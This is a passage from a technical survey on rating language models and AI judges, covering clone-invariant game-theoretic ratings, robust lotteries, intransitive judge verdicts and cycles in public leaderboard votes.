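In game theory this quantity is the regret for not having picked $a$. At a Nash equilibrium, where the players randomize independently, no player can gain by switching, so the best models have a rating of zero and the others have negative ratings.

This game can have many equilibria, which can give different ratings. Liu and colleagues choose one by starting with players who pick almost at random and gradually making them more responsive to their payoffs. The equilibrium this process reaches can depend on the starting point. If one of two options has nine extra copies, picking evenly among all the entries initially gives that option 10/11 of the weight. They therefore replace ordinary entropy with a measure that accounts for similarity between the picks' payoffs, so that a group of copies together starts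 with the same weight as a single item.

They tested the method on 17 language models and 500 prompts, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. Gemini 1.5 Pro also ranked first, so it may have favored its own answers. They then added copies of prompts on which it did badly. Its Elo rank had fallen sharply by 250 copies, but the three-player game still ranked it first at 500 copies. The game's rankings did change when they used ordinary entropy to choose the equilibrium.

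Liu and colleagues also simulated developers building models to maximize their ratings. With Elo, each new model improved mostly on whichever skill was most common among the prompts, and adding prompts that separated the average pair of models made this imbalance worse. With ratings from the game, the models improved on a wider range of skills. The simulated developers cared only about ratings, so the results show what each method rewards more than how real developers would behave.

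The method needs a verdict on every prompt for every pair of models. The test used eight verdicts for each combination of prompt and pair, more than half a million in total. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) offers another clone-invariant method for games with any number of players. It uses coarse correlated equilibria, in which the players' random picks can depend on one another, and avoids having to choose among several equilibria.

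### Few tasks, no weights and sudden jumps

The agent-against-task game can ignore most of the data. In the example with three tasks, the second player never picks task 2, so agent A's 93 to 74 lead over C on that task doesn't affect the result. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* found the same problem on a larger scale. With eight agents and 54 Atari games, Nash averaging used only four of the games and ranked four agents as tied for first. The tie included Rainbow, even though it was a Condorcet winner across the 54 games.

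The choice of tasks also depends heavily on who takes part. In the paper, adding a human player and an agent that acted at random changed three of the four games that Nash averaging used. On AgentBench, Nash averaging used two of the eight tasks and put 87% of the weight on the only one where GPT-4 didn't come first, leaving GPT-4 tied with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The scale of the scores also matters. Without rescaling, Nash averaging would evaluate the Atari agents entirely on a skiing game, because that game's scores are large negative numbers. Voting rules avoid this by using only each task's ranking of the agents. Alpha-Rank, applied to rescaled Atari scores, gave some weight to every game and ranked Rainbow first.

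Another objection is that these games set the task weights themselves. A developer might know that users ask for coding help ten times as often as for poetry, but a method that ignores copies of tasks also ignores this information. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* therefore rejects clone invariance for tasks and keeps it for agents, while Liu and colleagues argue that leaderboards open to everyone need both kinds. The right choice depends on why prompts are repeated. An evaluation should count repetition when many people independently ask similar questions, because that shows demand, but not when one person submits the same prompt hundreds of times to lower a rival's rating. An evaluator who controls the test set can choose the weights and has little reason to give that up.

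Equilibria can also jump when the data change slightly. Khalaf and colleagues illustrate this with three models and two groups of users. In both groups Model 1 beats Model 2 and Model 2 beats Model 3, each with an 80% win rate. English speakers prefer Model 1 to Model 3 80% of the time, but Spanish speakers prefer Model 3 to Model 1 80% of the time, so only the Spanish speakers' preferences form a cycle. The maximal lottery for the combined population depends on the share of English speakers:

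| Share of English speakers | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 49% | 49.5% | 1% | 49.5% |
| 51% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Between the second and third rows, two percent of the users change and Model 3's weight falls from almost half to zero. The change in average performance is much smaller. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that if no payoff in the matrix is off by more than some amount, the mixture computed from it loses by at most that amount on average. For example, if no margin is off by more than 0.04, the mixture still wins at least 48% of its contests with any opponent. A developer who cares only about the whole population can therefore tolerate such jumps. The jump matters a great deal to Spanish speakers, because they now always get Model 1, which loses to Model 3 80% of the time in their group.

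### Robust lotteries

Khalaf and colleagues propose robust lotteries as a remedy. Instead of one margin matrix, the developer specifies a set $\mathcal{M}$ of plausible ones, such as those for different mixes of users. The value of a lottery $p$ is its average margin in the worst case, over all matrices in the set and all opponents:

$$V(p) = \min_{M \in \mathcal{M}} \; \min_{q} \; p^\top M q$$

A robust lottery is one with the highest possible value. If the set contains only one matrix, it is a maximal lottery.

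The next table gives the lowest win rate that any opponent can force in each group of the English and Spanish example:

| Weights on Models 1, 2 and 3 | English speakers | Spanish speakers |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 (best for English speakers) | 50% | 20% |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 (best for Spanish speakers) | 30% | 50% |
| 1/2, 0, 1/2 | 35% | 35% |
| 2/3, 1/3, 0 (robust lottery) | 40% | 40% |

The robust lottery for all possible mixes of the two groups guarantees 40% in both groups. No lottery can guarantee more than 50%, because an opponent can use the same lottery and tie.

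The robust lottery gives a third of the weight to Model 2, although both groups strongly prefer Model 1 to Model 2. The lottery includes Model 2 because it beats Model 3, the only model that beats Model 1 among Spanish speakers. This makes sense for limiting losses against any rival, but less sense for giving each user an answer they like, since replacing Model 2 with Model 1 would please most users in both groups.

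Planning for every possible mix is also very cautious. Khalaf and colleagues let the developer set ρ, the largest share of the population that might move between groups. If 60% of users speak English and ρ is 0.1, the share of English speakers can be anywhere from 50% to 70%. Model 1 wins or ties against every rival throughout that range, so it gets all the weight. If ρ is 0.2, the share can fall to 40%, and the robust lottery gives 9% of the weight to Model 2. When the only uncertainty is sampling error in the size of the groups, the paper gives a formula for choosing ρ. With four groups and 10,000 votes, ρ is about 0.05 at 95% confidence.

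Several properties of maximal lotteries carry over. An item that wins or ties against every other item under every matrix in the set can get all the weight. If it also beats each rival under at least one matrix, it must get all the weight. An item gets no weight if some other item does better against every opponent under every matrix. Adding copies or weaker variants of an item doesn't change the weights of the other items. Population consistency doesn't carry over, because combining two sets of matrices can change which case is the worst.

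In tests on votes from public leaderboards, a larger ρ raised the win rate in the worst-off group and slightly lowered it in the best-off groups. But the method protects only the groups the developer has defined. If the votes are labeled by language but the real disagreement is between experts and beginners, a robust lottery can still serve either experts or beginners badly.

### Winners are only as good as the entrants

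All these methods rate items relative to the others in the population, so a Condorcet winner can still be a poor reward model. The margins of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 could come from three excellent reward models or three poor ones, and the maximal lottery would be the same.

Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge this limit for Nash averaging, which they say will work best with a varied set of agents and tasks. A task on which every agent gets the same score can't separate them, however important the task is. If every reward model overrates long answers equally, contests between them won't reveal it, and a new entrant without this flaw could beat them all. Adding copies of the existing reward models wouldn't reveal the flaw either, and clone invariance only stops the copies from changing the result. To judge whether the winner is good enough to use, a developer needs a standard from outside the population,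 such as a minimum accuracy on a shared test set or people's opinions of the policy it trains.

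## Experiments on the consistency of AI judges

A judge that compares two answers at a time can contradict itself. Researchers measure how often this happens by showing one judge every pair from a small set of answers to the same prompt and looking for cycles. Published rates range from under 1% to 68%, mostly because some studies count only true cycles while others also count ties that are inconsistent with the judge's other verdicts.

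### True cycles and contradictory ties

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested two now outdated OpenAI models from 2023, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, as judges. For each of the 805 instructions in the AlpacaEval benchmark, each judge compared the answers of three language models in pairs. It saw each pair four times, twice in each order. Xu and colleagues averaged the four probabilities that the judge gave to one model's answer, and treated an average between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie.

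They tried four trios of models, some far apart in quality and some close. The table gives the share of instructions with inconsistent verdicts, first with the tie rule and then without it, which leaves almost only true cycles:

| Trio of models | GPT-4-Turbo, with ties | GPT-4-Turbo, cycles | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All far apart | 4.0% | 0.2% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
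| One strong, two close | 6.0% | 1.2% | 22.5% | 0.2% |
| Two close, one weak | 4.0% | 1.0% | 22.9% | 1.9% |
| All close | 8.5% | 2.9% | 20.9% | 2.0% |

The larger figures include cases where A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C. That isn't necessarily a mistake, since two differences too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one. True cycles were rare for both judges, compared with the 25% that coin flips would produce. GPT-4-Turbo had the most when all three models were close in quality.

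GPT-3.5-Turbo's low cycle rate doesn't mean it judged well. On more than 96% of instructions, at least one of its three verdicts depended on which answer came first. Averaging over both orders cancels this position bias and often leaves the probability of preferring either answer near 50%. Xu and colleagues suspect that the small remaining preference comes from other fixed biases, such as favoring longer answers. Such a bias ranks answers consistently, regardless of their quality.

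Position bias also accompanied most of GPT-4-Turbo's inconsistencies. In the trio of closely matched models, all three verdicts stayed the same in both answer orders on 217 instructions, and only one of those instructions had an inconsistency. The inconsistency rate on the other 588 was 11%. Balancing the order of the answers reduced inconsistencies by between 17% and 44% compared with assigning it at random.

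A judge can become less sensitive to order and more cyclic at the same time. When Xu and colleagues asked GPT-4-Turbo to reason before giving its verdict, the number of instructions with stable verdicts rose from 217 to 301, but the number with inconsistencies rose from 68 to 153. Without the tie rule, the number with inconsistencies rose from 23 to 47. Giving the judge a checklist of questions about each instruction barely helped, lowering the number with inconsistencies from 68 to 64.

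### From single instructions to rankings of models

Cycles on single instructions mostly disappear when results are averaged across instructions. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo compare all 190 pairs of 20 models and found no cycle among the overall win rates. A cycle appeared when they replaced each average of four verdicts with one verdict picked at random: Qwen1.5 72B beat Yi 34B, which beat Claude 3 Opus, which beat Qwen1.5 72B.

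Even without cycles, the ranking depended on the choice of baseline. AlpacaEval ranks models by their win rate against one fixed opponent, so Xu and colleagues made 20 rankings, using each model in turn as the opponent. Only 20% of the models kept the same rank in all 20. For example, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o tied when compared with each other, but against Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4-Turbo won 72% of comparisons and GPT-4o won 68%. Sampling error probably explains some of the changes in rank, since a small shift in win rate can reverse the order of two closely matched models.

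Xu and colleagues therefore recommend a round-robin tournament, in which every model meets every other and a Bradley-Terry fit turns the results into scores. They checked the rankings against Chatbot Arena, a website where the public votes on pairs of chatbot answers. The table shows the rank correlations, with and without a correction for the judge's preference for long answers:

| | Fixed baseline | Round robin |
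|---|---|---|
| No correction for length | 81.4% | 85.4% |
| Correction for length | 95.0% | 96.4% |

The tournament added 4.0 points without the length correction and 1.4 points with it. The length correction added 13.6 points with a fixed baseline and 11.0 with a tournament. A preference for long answers is consistent, so it creates no cycles, yet it harmed these rankings far more than the choice of baseline did. The gap is this large partly because Xu and colleagues used as their reference a version of the Chatbot Arena ranking that already adjusts for style.

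A full tournament requires many matches because it compares each new model with every model already in the ranking. Xu and colleagues reduce the number of matches by repeatedly pairing the new model with the one whose current score is closest to its own. The number of opponents then grows only with the logarithm of the size of the ranking, and the results were nearly as good as those of the full tournament.

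### How a low rate can affect most documents

Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, used more answers per prompt. They took 30 articles with eight machine-written summaries each and asked four judges to compare every pair of summaries, three times per pair. Separate prompts asked about coherence, fluency, relevance and consistency with the article. These are the results for coherence, with the last column showing how well each judge's win counts matched the human ranking of the eight summarization systems (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none):

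| Judge | Cyclic triples | Articles with a cycle | Cyclic triples in the worst article | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.8% | 33% | 3.6% | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.4% | 47% | 7.1% | 0.71 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 2.2% | 50% | 14.3% | 0.64 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 4.1% | 50% | 30.4% | 0.07 |

Across all four criteria, between 33% and 67% of articles had at least one cycle. These rates are much higher than the rates for triples because each article's eight summaries form 56 triples, and one cyclic triple is enough to count the article. If every triple had an independent 0.8% chance of being cyclic, 36% of articles would contain a cycle, close to the 33% for Llama. The same calculation gives 90% for Mistral, but only 50% of articles had a cycle, so Mistral's cycles were concentrated in fewer articles.

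Some concentration of cycles is unavoidable, because a single wrong verdict can create several. If a judge ranks eight summaries consistently except that the worst beats the best, six triples become cyclic. Reversing the verdict on two neighbors in the ranking creates no cycle. Mistral's worst article had 17 cyclic triples out of a possible 20, so its verdicts there were no more consistent than coin flips. Gupta and Kumar don't describe balancing the order of the two summaries, so position bias may have contributed to the cycles.

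Gupta and Kumar also tested whether repairing the cycles improves the final ranking. One method finds the fewest verdicts that must be removed to eliminate all cycles. Compared with counting wins, it matched the human ranking on one more pair of systems for Llama and one fewer for GPT-4o mini, and made no difference for the other two. They conclude that cycles are more useful for finding articles that need human attention than for correcting the ranking.

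### Newer judges

*Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested newer judges, although these are now about a year old. On questions from RewardBench 2, 5% to 9% of the groups of four answers contained at least one cycle, depending on the judge. The rate was 5.0% for GPT-5.2 and 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2.

These percentages look higher than those of the older judges because they count groups of four instead of triples. Coin flips would produce a cycle in 62.5% of groups of four. At most two of the four triples in a group can be cyclic, so if 5.0% of GPT-5.2's groups contain a cycle, at most 2.5% of its triples are cyclic. The same calculation gives at most 4.1% for DeepSeek-V3.2, which had cycles in 8.2% of groups. These limits are in about the same range as the rates in Gupta and Kumar's test, though the tasks differ too much to show whether judges have improved.

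### Removing cycles from training rewards

Counting wins can give every answer in a cycle the same reward. To avoid this, Liu and colleagues propose a method called Topological Consensus Rewards, which turns the verdicts on each group of answers into rewards as follows:

1. The judge compares every pair of answers, and may call a tie.
2. The method builds a ranking. It moves answers that lose to none of the remaining ones to the front and answers that beat none of them to the back. If there are no such answers, it picks the one with the most wins minus losses.
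3. It deletes every verdict that contradicts the ranking.
4. Each answer's reward is its remaining wins minus its remaining losses.

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. All three tie in step 2, so the method has to pick one arbitrarily. If it picks A, it drops the verdict for C over A. The ranking is then A, B, C, with rewards of 1, 0 and −1. If it picks B, B gets the highest reward. The policy now receives feedback, but the verdicts gave no reason to favor any of the answers.

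Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3 14B on 1,000 prompts, with another Qwen model as the judge, and ran each method five times. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, models trained with the new method scored 52.9, and those trained by counting wins scored 51.6. The difference is about two standard errors, which is weak evidence of an improvement. Models trained after deleting a random verdict from each cycle scored 51.6, and those trained after reversing one scored 51.0.

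They also compared their method with HodgeRank, which uses the scores from a Hodge decomposition. When the judge compares every pair, these scores are each answer's wins minus losses, divided by a constant. GRPO's rescaling removes the constant, so HodgeRank and counting wins should give the same rewards, except perhaps when there are ties. Yet HodgeRank scored 52.5, 0.9 points more than counting wins. If nearly identical methods can differ by that much, an advantage of 1.3 points could easily be chance.

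The new method beat counting wins on the first turn of MT-Bench, a test of conversation, by 8.06 to 7.58. With a smaller policy and a different training algorithm, it gained 0.6 points on Arena-Hard and did slightly worse on a writing benchmark.

### Breaking ties and filtering training data

Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, found that most inconsistencies in their data came from contradictory ties. The usual procedure asks the judge twice, in opposite orders, and records a tie if the verdicts differ. TrustJudge uses the judge's probabilities instead of only its final verdicts. For example:

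| | A wins | Tie | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shown first | 70% | 10% | 20% |
| B shown first | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| Total | 110% | 20% | 70% |

The usual procedure would call this a tie, because A wins in the first order and B wins in the second. TrustJudge adds up the probabilities and picks A. Another version uses the verdict from the order in which the judge's text has lower perplexity, a measure of how unexpected the text is to the model.

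The next table shows how adding the probabilities affected groups of four answers. A group counts as inconsistent if it contains a cycle or a contradictory tie, and accuracy is the share of pairs on which the judge picked the answer that the reference labels favored:

| Judge | Inconsistent groups before | After | Accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.4% | 8.1% | 72.1% | 78.9% |
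| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.3% | 3.8% | 75.7% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4o | 11.7% | 2.8% | 78.7% | 81.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.2% | 1.9% | 80.4% | 81.6% |

The gains in accuracy come partly from the scoring rule, which counts a tie as wrong when the labels favor one answer. If a judge called ties on 10% of such pairs, breaking them at random would raise its accuracy by 5 points on average. The probabilities may well break ties better than chance, but the table doesn't separate that improvement from the gain due to simply having fewer ties.

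Wang and colleagues also address conflicts between a judge's grades and its pairwise comparisons. Llama 3.1 70B's grades on a five-point scale disagreed with its comparisons in 23.3% of cases, often because it gave two unequal answers the same grade. TrustJudge uses a 100-point scale and averages the possible grades, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. If a judge gives 80 and 90 equal probability, for example, the grade is 85. This reduced the disagreement to 14.9%.

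*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method for removing inconsistent verdicts from a judge's training data. Qwen2.5-Max, a stronger judge than the one being trained, compared the answers of 14 language models in both orders, with conflicting verdicts again recorded as ties. The method finds groups in which a chain of wins and ties leads from every answer to every other. It ranks the answers within each group by their wins, then keeps only the verdicts that fit the resulting order. Yu and colleagues trained a small Qwen judge on the remaining data, about 80% of the original.

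Their measure is the share of answers that belong to such a group, and it gives much higher percentages than the other measures. Suppose a judge ranks seven answers consistently, except that its verdict on the best and the worst changes with the order in which they are shown. That pair counts as a tie, which links the bottom of the ranking to the top, so all seven answers count as inconsistent because of one pair out of 21. Qwen2.5-Max scored 68% by this measure, which doesn't mean it contradicted itself on 68% of comparisons.

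Training on the filtered data reduced the measure of inconsistency from 64.3% to 50.5%, but agreement with people rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Yu and colleagues suggest that ambiguous comparisons in the training data cause much of the inconsistency. Filtering them out can make a judge more consistent without bringing its verdicts much closer to people's preferences.

### One noisy ranking or several rankings

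Liu and colleagues assume that cycles are mostly random errors around one true ranking, and Gupta and Kumar describe the cycles they found as sparse noise. Chawla and colleagues instead argue that a language model can switch between several rankings, each of them consistent.

Chawla and colleagues gave seven open-weight models every pair from four sets of 50 items. The models chose the funnier of two jokes, the larger of two US cities, the isotope with the longer half-life, and the person a runaway car should hit. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred sacrificing the old woman to sacrificing the athlete. The researchers repeated each comparison many times and tested whether the choices satisfied strong stochastic transitivity, as choices based on a single ranking with ordinary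 noise should. The test rejected a single ranking in nearly all cases.

The violations varied widely in size. With the wording and order fixed, the average shortfall exceeded the level expected from noise by 9.2 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas, but by 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on cities. With so many comparisons, a test can detect a violation too small to matter in practice.

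Chawla and colleagues then fitted a model that allows up to five sets of scores. For each choice, the language model uses set $k$ with probability $\pi_k$. With probability $\alpha_k$ it then picks at random, and otherwise it follows the Bradley-Terry formula with the scores $s_{ik}$ and $s_{jk}$:

$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \sum_k \pi_k \left[ \frac{\alpha_k}{2} + \frac{1-\alpha_k}{1+e^{-(s_{ik}-s_{jk})}} \right]$$

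They tested this model on pairs of items left out of the fit. In most cases, it predicted the choices at least as well as a single set of scores did, with the largest gains on the car dilemmas and half-lives. Because the test pairs were new, the extra parameters alone can't explain the gains.

But mixtures don't explain every violation. The fit for Gemma 4 31B on the car dilemmas put essentially all the weight on one set of scores, even though the model's choices violated strong transitivity by 3.3 points more than noise would explain. On the same task, the fit for DeepSeek-R1 14B used almost all five sets, so the limit of five may have been too low.

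A model can use several consistent rankings without having several sets of values. For example, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th-largest US city, third in two of its rankings and 41st in the ranking it used most. Cities have a correct order by size, so both placements are errors, even though they follow a pattern that random noise wouldn't produce.

The apparent conflict with the other studies depends partly on how often each comparison is repeated and which statistic is used. Suppose a judge ranks three answers A, B, C 70% of the time and C, A, B the other 30%, switching at random from one comparison to the next. A beats B every time, B beats C 70% of the time, and A beats C 70% of the time. If a researcher asks about each pair once, the verdicts form a cycle 21% of the time (100% × 70% × 30%). If the researcher repeats each comparison many times and takes the majority, the ranking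 is A, B, C and the cycle disappears, just as a cycle caused by random noise would. But because A always beats B, strong transitivity requires A to beat C every time too, so Chawla and colleagues' test would reject a single ranking.

The tasks also differ. RewardBench 2 includes one correct answer among four, and a good judge should prefer it to all the others, which leaves fewer possible cycles. Sets of 50 jokes or dilemmas contain many close calls, and people don't agree on a correct order. Choosing whom a car should hit is also quite different from judging an answer, so Chawla and colleagues' results may not fully apply to overseers.

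Gupta and Kumar named a single criterion in each prompt, and cycles still appeared in at least a third of the articles. This suggests that switching between broad criteria doesn't fully explain judges' cycles. Even with one criterion, a judge could weigh different aspects of coherence in different comparisons, or make errors.

### Why consistency is not accuracy

A judge that always prefers the longer answer never produces a cycle, because answers can always be ranked by length. Its verdicts don't change when the answers are reordered or the comparison is repeated, so it would pass every consistency test in this section. It would still be a bad overseer, because a policy trained on its verdicts would learn to write long answers.

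Cycles can reveal only some errors. If a true ranking exists, every cyclic triple contains at least one wrong verdict. Each triple has three verdicts, and when every pair is compared, each verdict belongs to the same number of triples, so the share of wrong verdicts is at least a third of the share of cyclic triples. On coherence, 4.1% of Mistral Small's triples were cyclic, which implies only that at least 1.4% of its verdicts were wrong. Yet its ranking of the eight systems hardly agreed with people's.

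Most errors probably leave no cycle. With the prompt that Liu and colleagues used for their main training experiments, Qwen3 32B was right on 85.7% of comparisons between a correct answer and a wrong one. If each verdict were independently wrong with a probability of 14.3%, the chance of a cycle in a triple would be

$$0.857^2 \times 0.143 + 0.857 \times 0.143^2 \approx 12\%$$

The first term is the chance that only the verdict on the best and worst answers is wrong, and the second is the chance that only that verdict is right. In fact, 6.7% of groups of four had a cycle, so at most 3.4% of triples were cyclic. The comparison is rough because the cycles can also involve pairs of wrong answers. But it suggests that many of the judge's mistakes either follow a consistent bias or swap adjacent answers in the ranking, and deleting cycles can't correct either kind.

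The same judge also produced fewer cycles, but became less accurate, when it was prompted to call a tie whenever it was in doubt. Cycles fell to 2.3% of groups and accuracy fell to 76.8%. Under the paper's definition, a tie can't be part of a cycle, so a judge can look more consistent just by avoiding difficult decisions. The drop in accuracy didn't necessarily harm training. Policies trained by counting wins scored 51.6 with the cautious prompt and 50.6 with the most accurate one, a difference within the variation between runs.

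Gupta and Kumar's criteria show a similar mismatch. Averaged over the four judges, cycles appeared in 48% of articles for relevance and 50% for consistency with the article. But when the judges graded each summary from 1 to 5, their grades for relevance were far more informative. Gupta and Kumar needed a range of about 3 grades for relevance, and almost all 5 for consistency, to include the human grade at least 90% of the time. A judge that is always too strict would also need a wide range, so the width of the range isn't a pure test of ranking ability either.

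Removing cycles can still help by giving the policy feedback where counting wins gives none, and by correcting some random errors. Checking for cycles requires no human labels, and it can direct human reviewers to cases where the judge is unreliable. But to catch a judge that always prefers the longer answer, a developer needs cases where people have established that the shorter answer is better.

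## Cycles in public leaderboards of language models

Public leaderboards rank chat models, not reward models, but they collect votes from very large numbers of people, which the experiments on judges lack. The main example is Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and then Arena. Its voters write their own prompts, don't know which models they are comparing, and can call a tie. The site pools the votes and fits Bradley-Terry scores to them.

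The pooled votes are only slightly cyclic, but the voters may still disagree, because a ranking can fit the pooled votes well and still match the preferences of a large minority poorly.

### How cyclic the votes are

Xing started with 57,477 Chatbot Arena contests between 64 models. Removing ties and every pair with fewer than 100 decisive votes left 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes. The cyclic share of the log-odds was 4.2%. In bootstrap simulations in which a Bradley-Terry ranking was true, noise alone produced an average cyclic share of 2.5%, and only 0.8% of simulations reached 4.2%.

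After allowing for noise, Xing estimates that describing the votes by scores loses only about 0.0013 bits per comparison. Predicting an even split between two models would lose about as much if one truly beat the other 52% of the time.

There is moderate evidence that the excess is real. It remains significant whether the minimum number of votes per pair is set at 50 (p = 0.046) or 200 (p = 0.008). But ties made up 31% of the original contests, and counting each one as half a win for both sides weakens the result to p = 0.06. The test also assumes that votes are independent. The overall misfit was about 1.6 times what independent votes would produce. Since each pair had about 200 votes, an average correlation of 0.003 between votes on the same pair could explain that misfit, and users who vote repeatedly might easily create that much correlation.

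Xing suspects that people overlook important differences between answers, and the results for different kinds of prompt loosely fit this idea. The cyclic share was 8.1% for coding prompts, compared with the 4.5% expected from noise, while math prompts showed no excess. However, the coding excess was not statistically significant at the 5% level (p = 0.088).

The votes can have a clear winner despite such inconsistencies. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) examined an early set of Chatbot Arena votes in which GPT-4 beat every other selected model, making it a Condorcet winner. The votes on some weaker models, such as Alpaca 13B and Dolly 12B, violated strong stochastic transitivity, but GPT-4 still came first. Cycles could still exist among pairs that rarely met. Xing's 74 pairs are 15% of the 496 possible pairs of 32 models.

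Cycles may disappear with more data. In *Game Arena* (2026), eight language models played Werewolf, a game of bluffing and accusation. Random samples of 1,000 games contained about two cycles on average, but the full set of results contained none. Werewolf games have definite winners, so these results don't show how often human votes form cycles, but sampling noise affects votes in the same way.

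### Near-copies and the Bradley-Terry model

A much larger set of votes shows that the Bradley-Terry model can also fail without any cycle. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, analyzed 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models. They expected people to compare two nearly identical models on the few details that differ, so that the better one wins more consistently than its score implies. Unrelated models differ in many ways, so votes between them depend more on taste.

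They tested this by adding a multiplier $k$ to the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$\text{log-odds of } i \text{ over } j = k\,(s_i - s_j)$$

For unrelated models $k$ is 1. A higher value means that the votes are more lopsided than the scores predict. The next table gives the estimates for related models, with ties removed unless noted:

| Pair of models | Votes from 2023–24 | 95% interval | Ties as half wins | Votes from 2025 |
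|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.20 to 1.76 | 1.19 | 1.24 |
| Sizes of one generation | 1.26 | 1.14 to 1.34 | 1.10 | 1.15 |
| Same lab, different generation | 1.12 | 1.01 to 1.19 | 1.06 | 1.17 |

For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, although their results against other models implied 60.3%. A multiplier of 1.37 turns a predicted win rate of 55% into 57%, and one of 70% into 76%. People also called ties more often between versions of one model (44% of votes) than between unrelated models (35%), so the estimates change a lot depending on how ties are treated.

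A positive multiplier never changes which model is ahead, so it can't create a majority cycle, but it can produce a cyclic share. Suppose A and B are versions of one model, C is unrelated, and their scores are 0.6, 0.1 and 0. If the score gap between A and B is multiplied by 1.37, A beats B 66.5% of the time, B beats C 52.5%, and A beats C 64.6%. A does worse against C than against B, even though C is weaker. The majorities still form a ranking, but the cyclic share of the log-odds is 1.4%. Near-copies could explain some of the excess that Xing found. The effect of near-copies also fits poorly with inattention as the main explanation, because inattention would make models that are hard to tell apart look closer than they are, whereas near-copies look further apart.

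Correcting for near-copies barely changes the leaderboard. The corrected and original rankings have a correlation of 0.9999, no model moves more than three places, and no two related models swap places. About 89% of the votes compare unrelated models, so these votes largely determine the scores.

Bakshi and colleagues also compared the Bradley-Terry model with more flexible ones, including one that can represent cycles because it gives each chat model extra numbers. On new votes, the flexible models improved the average prediction score by at most 0.02%, and they did worse than Bradley-Terry on pairs of chat models missing from the fitting data. If strong, stable cycles were common in the pooled votes, a model that can represent them should have predicted noticeably better.

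### A clear overall winner can hide disagreement

The Arena votes from 2025 have a clear winner when pooled. Khalaf and colleagues selected 37,109 votes on 23 models, with prompts in English, Polish, Russian or Chinese. The maximal lottery for these votes puts all its weight on Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it beat or tied with each of the other 22 models.

A model can win the pooled vote but lose within a group, as in the earlier example of English and Spanish speakers. Here, 71% of the votes were on English prompts, so a model preferred by users writing in English can win overall even if users of the other three languages prefer a rival. This can happen without a cycle, so checking for cycles may not reveal it.

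The robust lottery, which guards against the worst mix of groups, spreads its weight over four models when the groups are the four languages:

| Model | Maximal lottery | Robust lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 36.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0% | 29.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (experimental version) | 0% | 27.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0% | 6.7% |

On votes not used to choose the weights, the robust lottery raised the win rate of the worst-off language group. It also overfit less, with a win rate about 2 percentage points lower on new votes than on the votes used to compute it, compared with about 6 points lower for the maximal lottery. The selection of these four models is less certain than it may appear from the percentages, because OpenAI's o3 also received weight when Khalaf and colleagues resampled the votes.

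The paper's examples of disagreement between languages are less convincing. It reports that two randomly chosen groups favor different models between 42% and 47% of the time for the five most disputed pairs. For Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Opus 4, English users favored Opus and the other three groups favored Gemini, but those three groups supplied only 5, 17 and 10 votes on this pair. If two models were equally good in every language, English would still be alone on one side about one time in eight. A search for the largest disagreements among all 253 pairs of the 23 models should therefore find several such splits by chance. The improvement on new votes is better evidence that the language groups really differ.

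### Two populations with the same win rates

Robust lotteries require the developer to have already identified the groups. In *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026) look for a ranking that serves groups nobody has labeled. Their first example shows a limit on what any method can learn from win rates alone. Suppose 60% of users rank six models in the order A, B, C, D, E, F, and the other 40% rank them in reverse. Each model then beats every model after it in the alphabet by 60% to 40%, and Bradley-Terry scores rank them from A to F.

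A second population can have the same win rates. It contains ten equal groups with ten different rankings, but every user's favorite is A, B or C. A leaderboard's top three therefore includes every user's favorite in this population. In the first population, the same three models are the least favorite of 40% of users. Both populations have the same margin matrix, so they also have the same cyclic share and the same maximal lottery, which puts all its weight on A.

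Haghtalab and colleagues use a condition called local stability to tell such cases apart. A list of $k$ models is locally stable if, for each model outside it, at most $1/k$ of users prefer that model to everything on the list. In the first population, 40% of users, more than a third, prefer F to all of the top three, so that list is not locally stable. Replacing C with F makes it locally stable, because every user's favorite is then on the list.

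To build such a list, the method collects several comparisons from each user, picks models that serve many users well, and then focuses on the users those models don't serve well. A variant that adds one model at a time produces a full ranking.

The test used simulated users because the method has to choose which models each person compares. Haghtalab and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry ranking to the real Arena votes in each of 20 prompt categories, then gave each simulated user a random variation on one of these rankings. With small variations, the overall Bradley-Terry ranking failed local stability for the top four and the top five. With moderate variations, it failed only for the top five. The new method's rankings were locally stable for lists of every length.

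These failures are mild, and they depend on the assumption that users divide by prompt category. The simulation treats a request for code and a request for a poem as coming from different people, even when one person makes both. The mathematical guarantee is also much weaker than the simulated results. For a list of $k$ models, it allows roughly $16/k$ of the users to prefer the same outside model, so it rules out nothing for lists of 16 or fewer.

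### Five rankings instead of one

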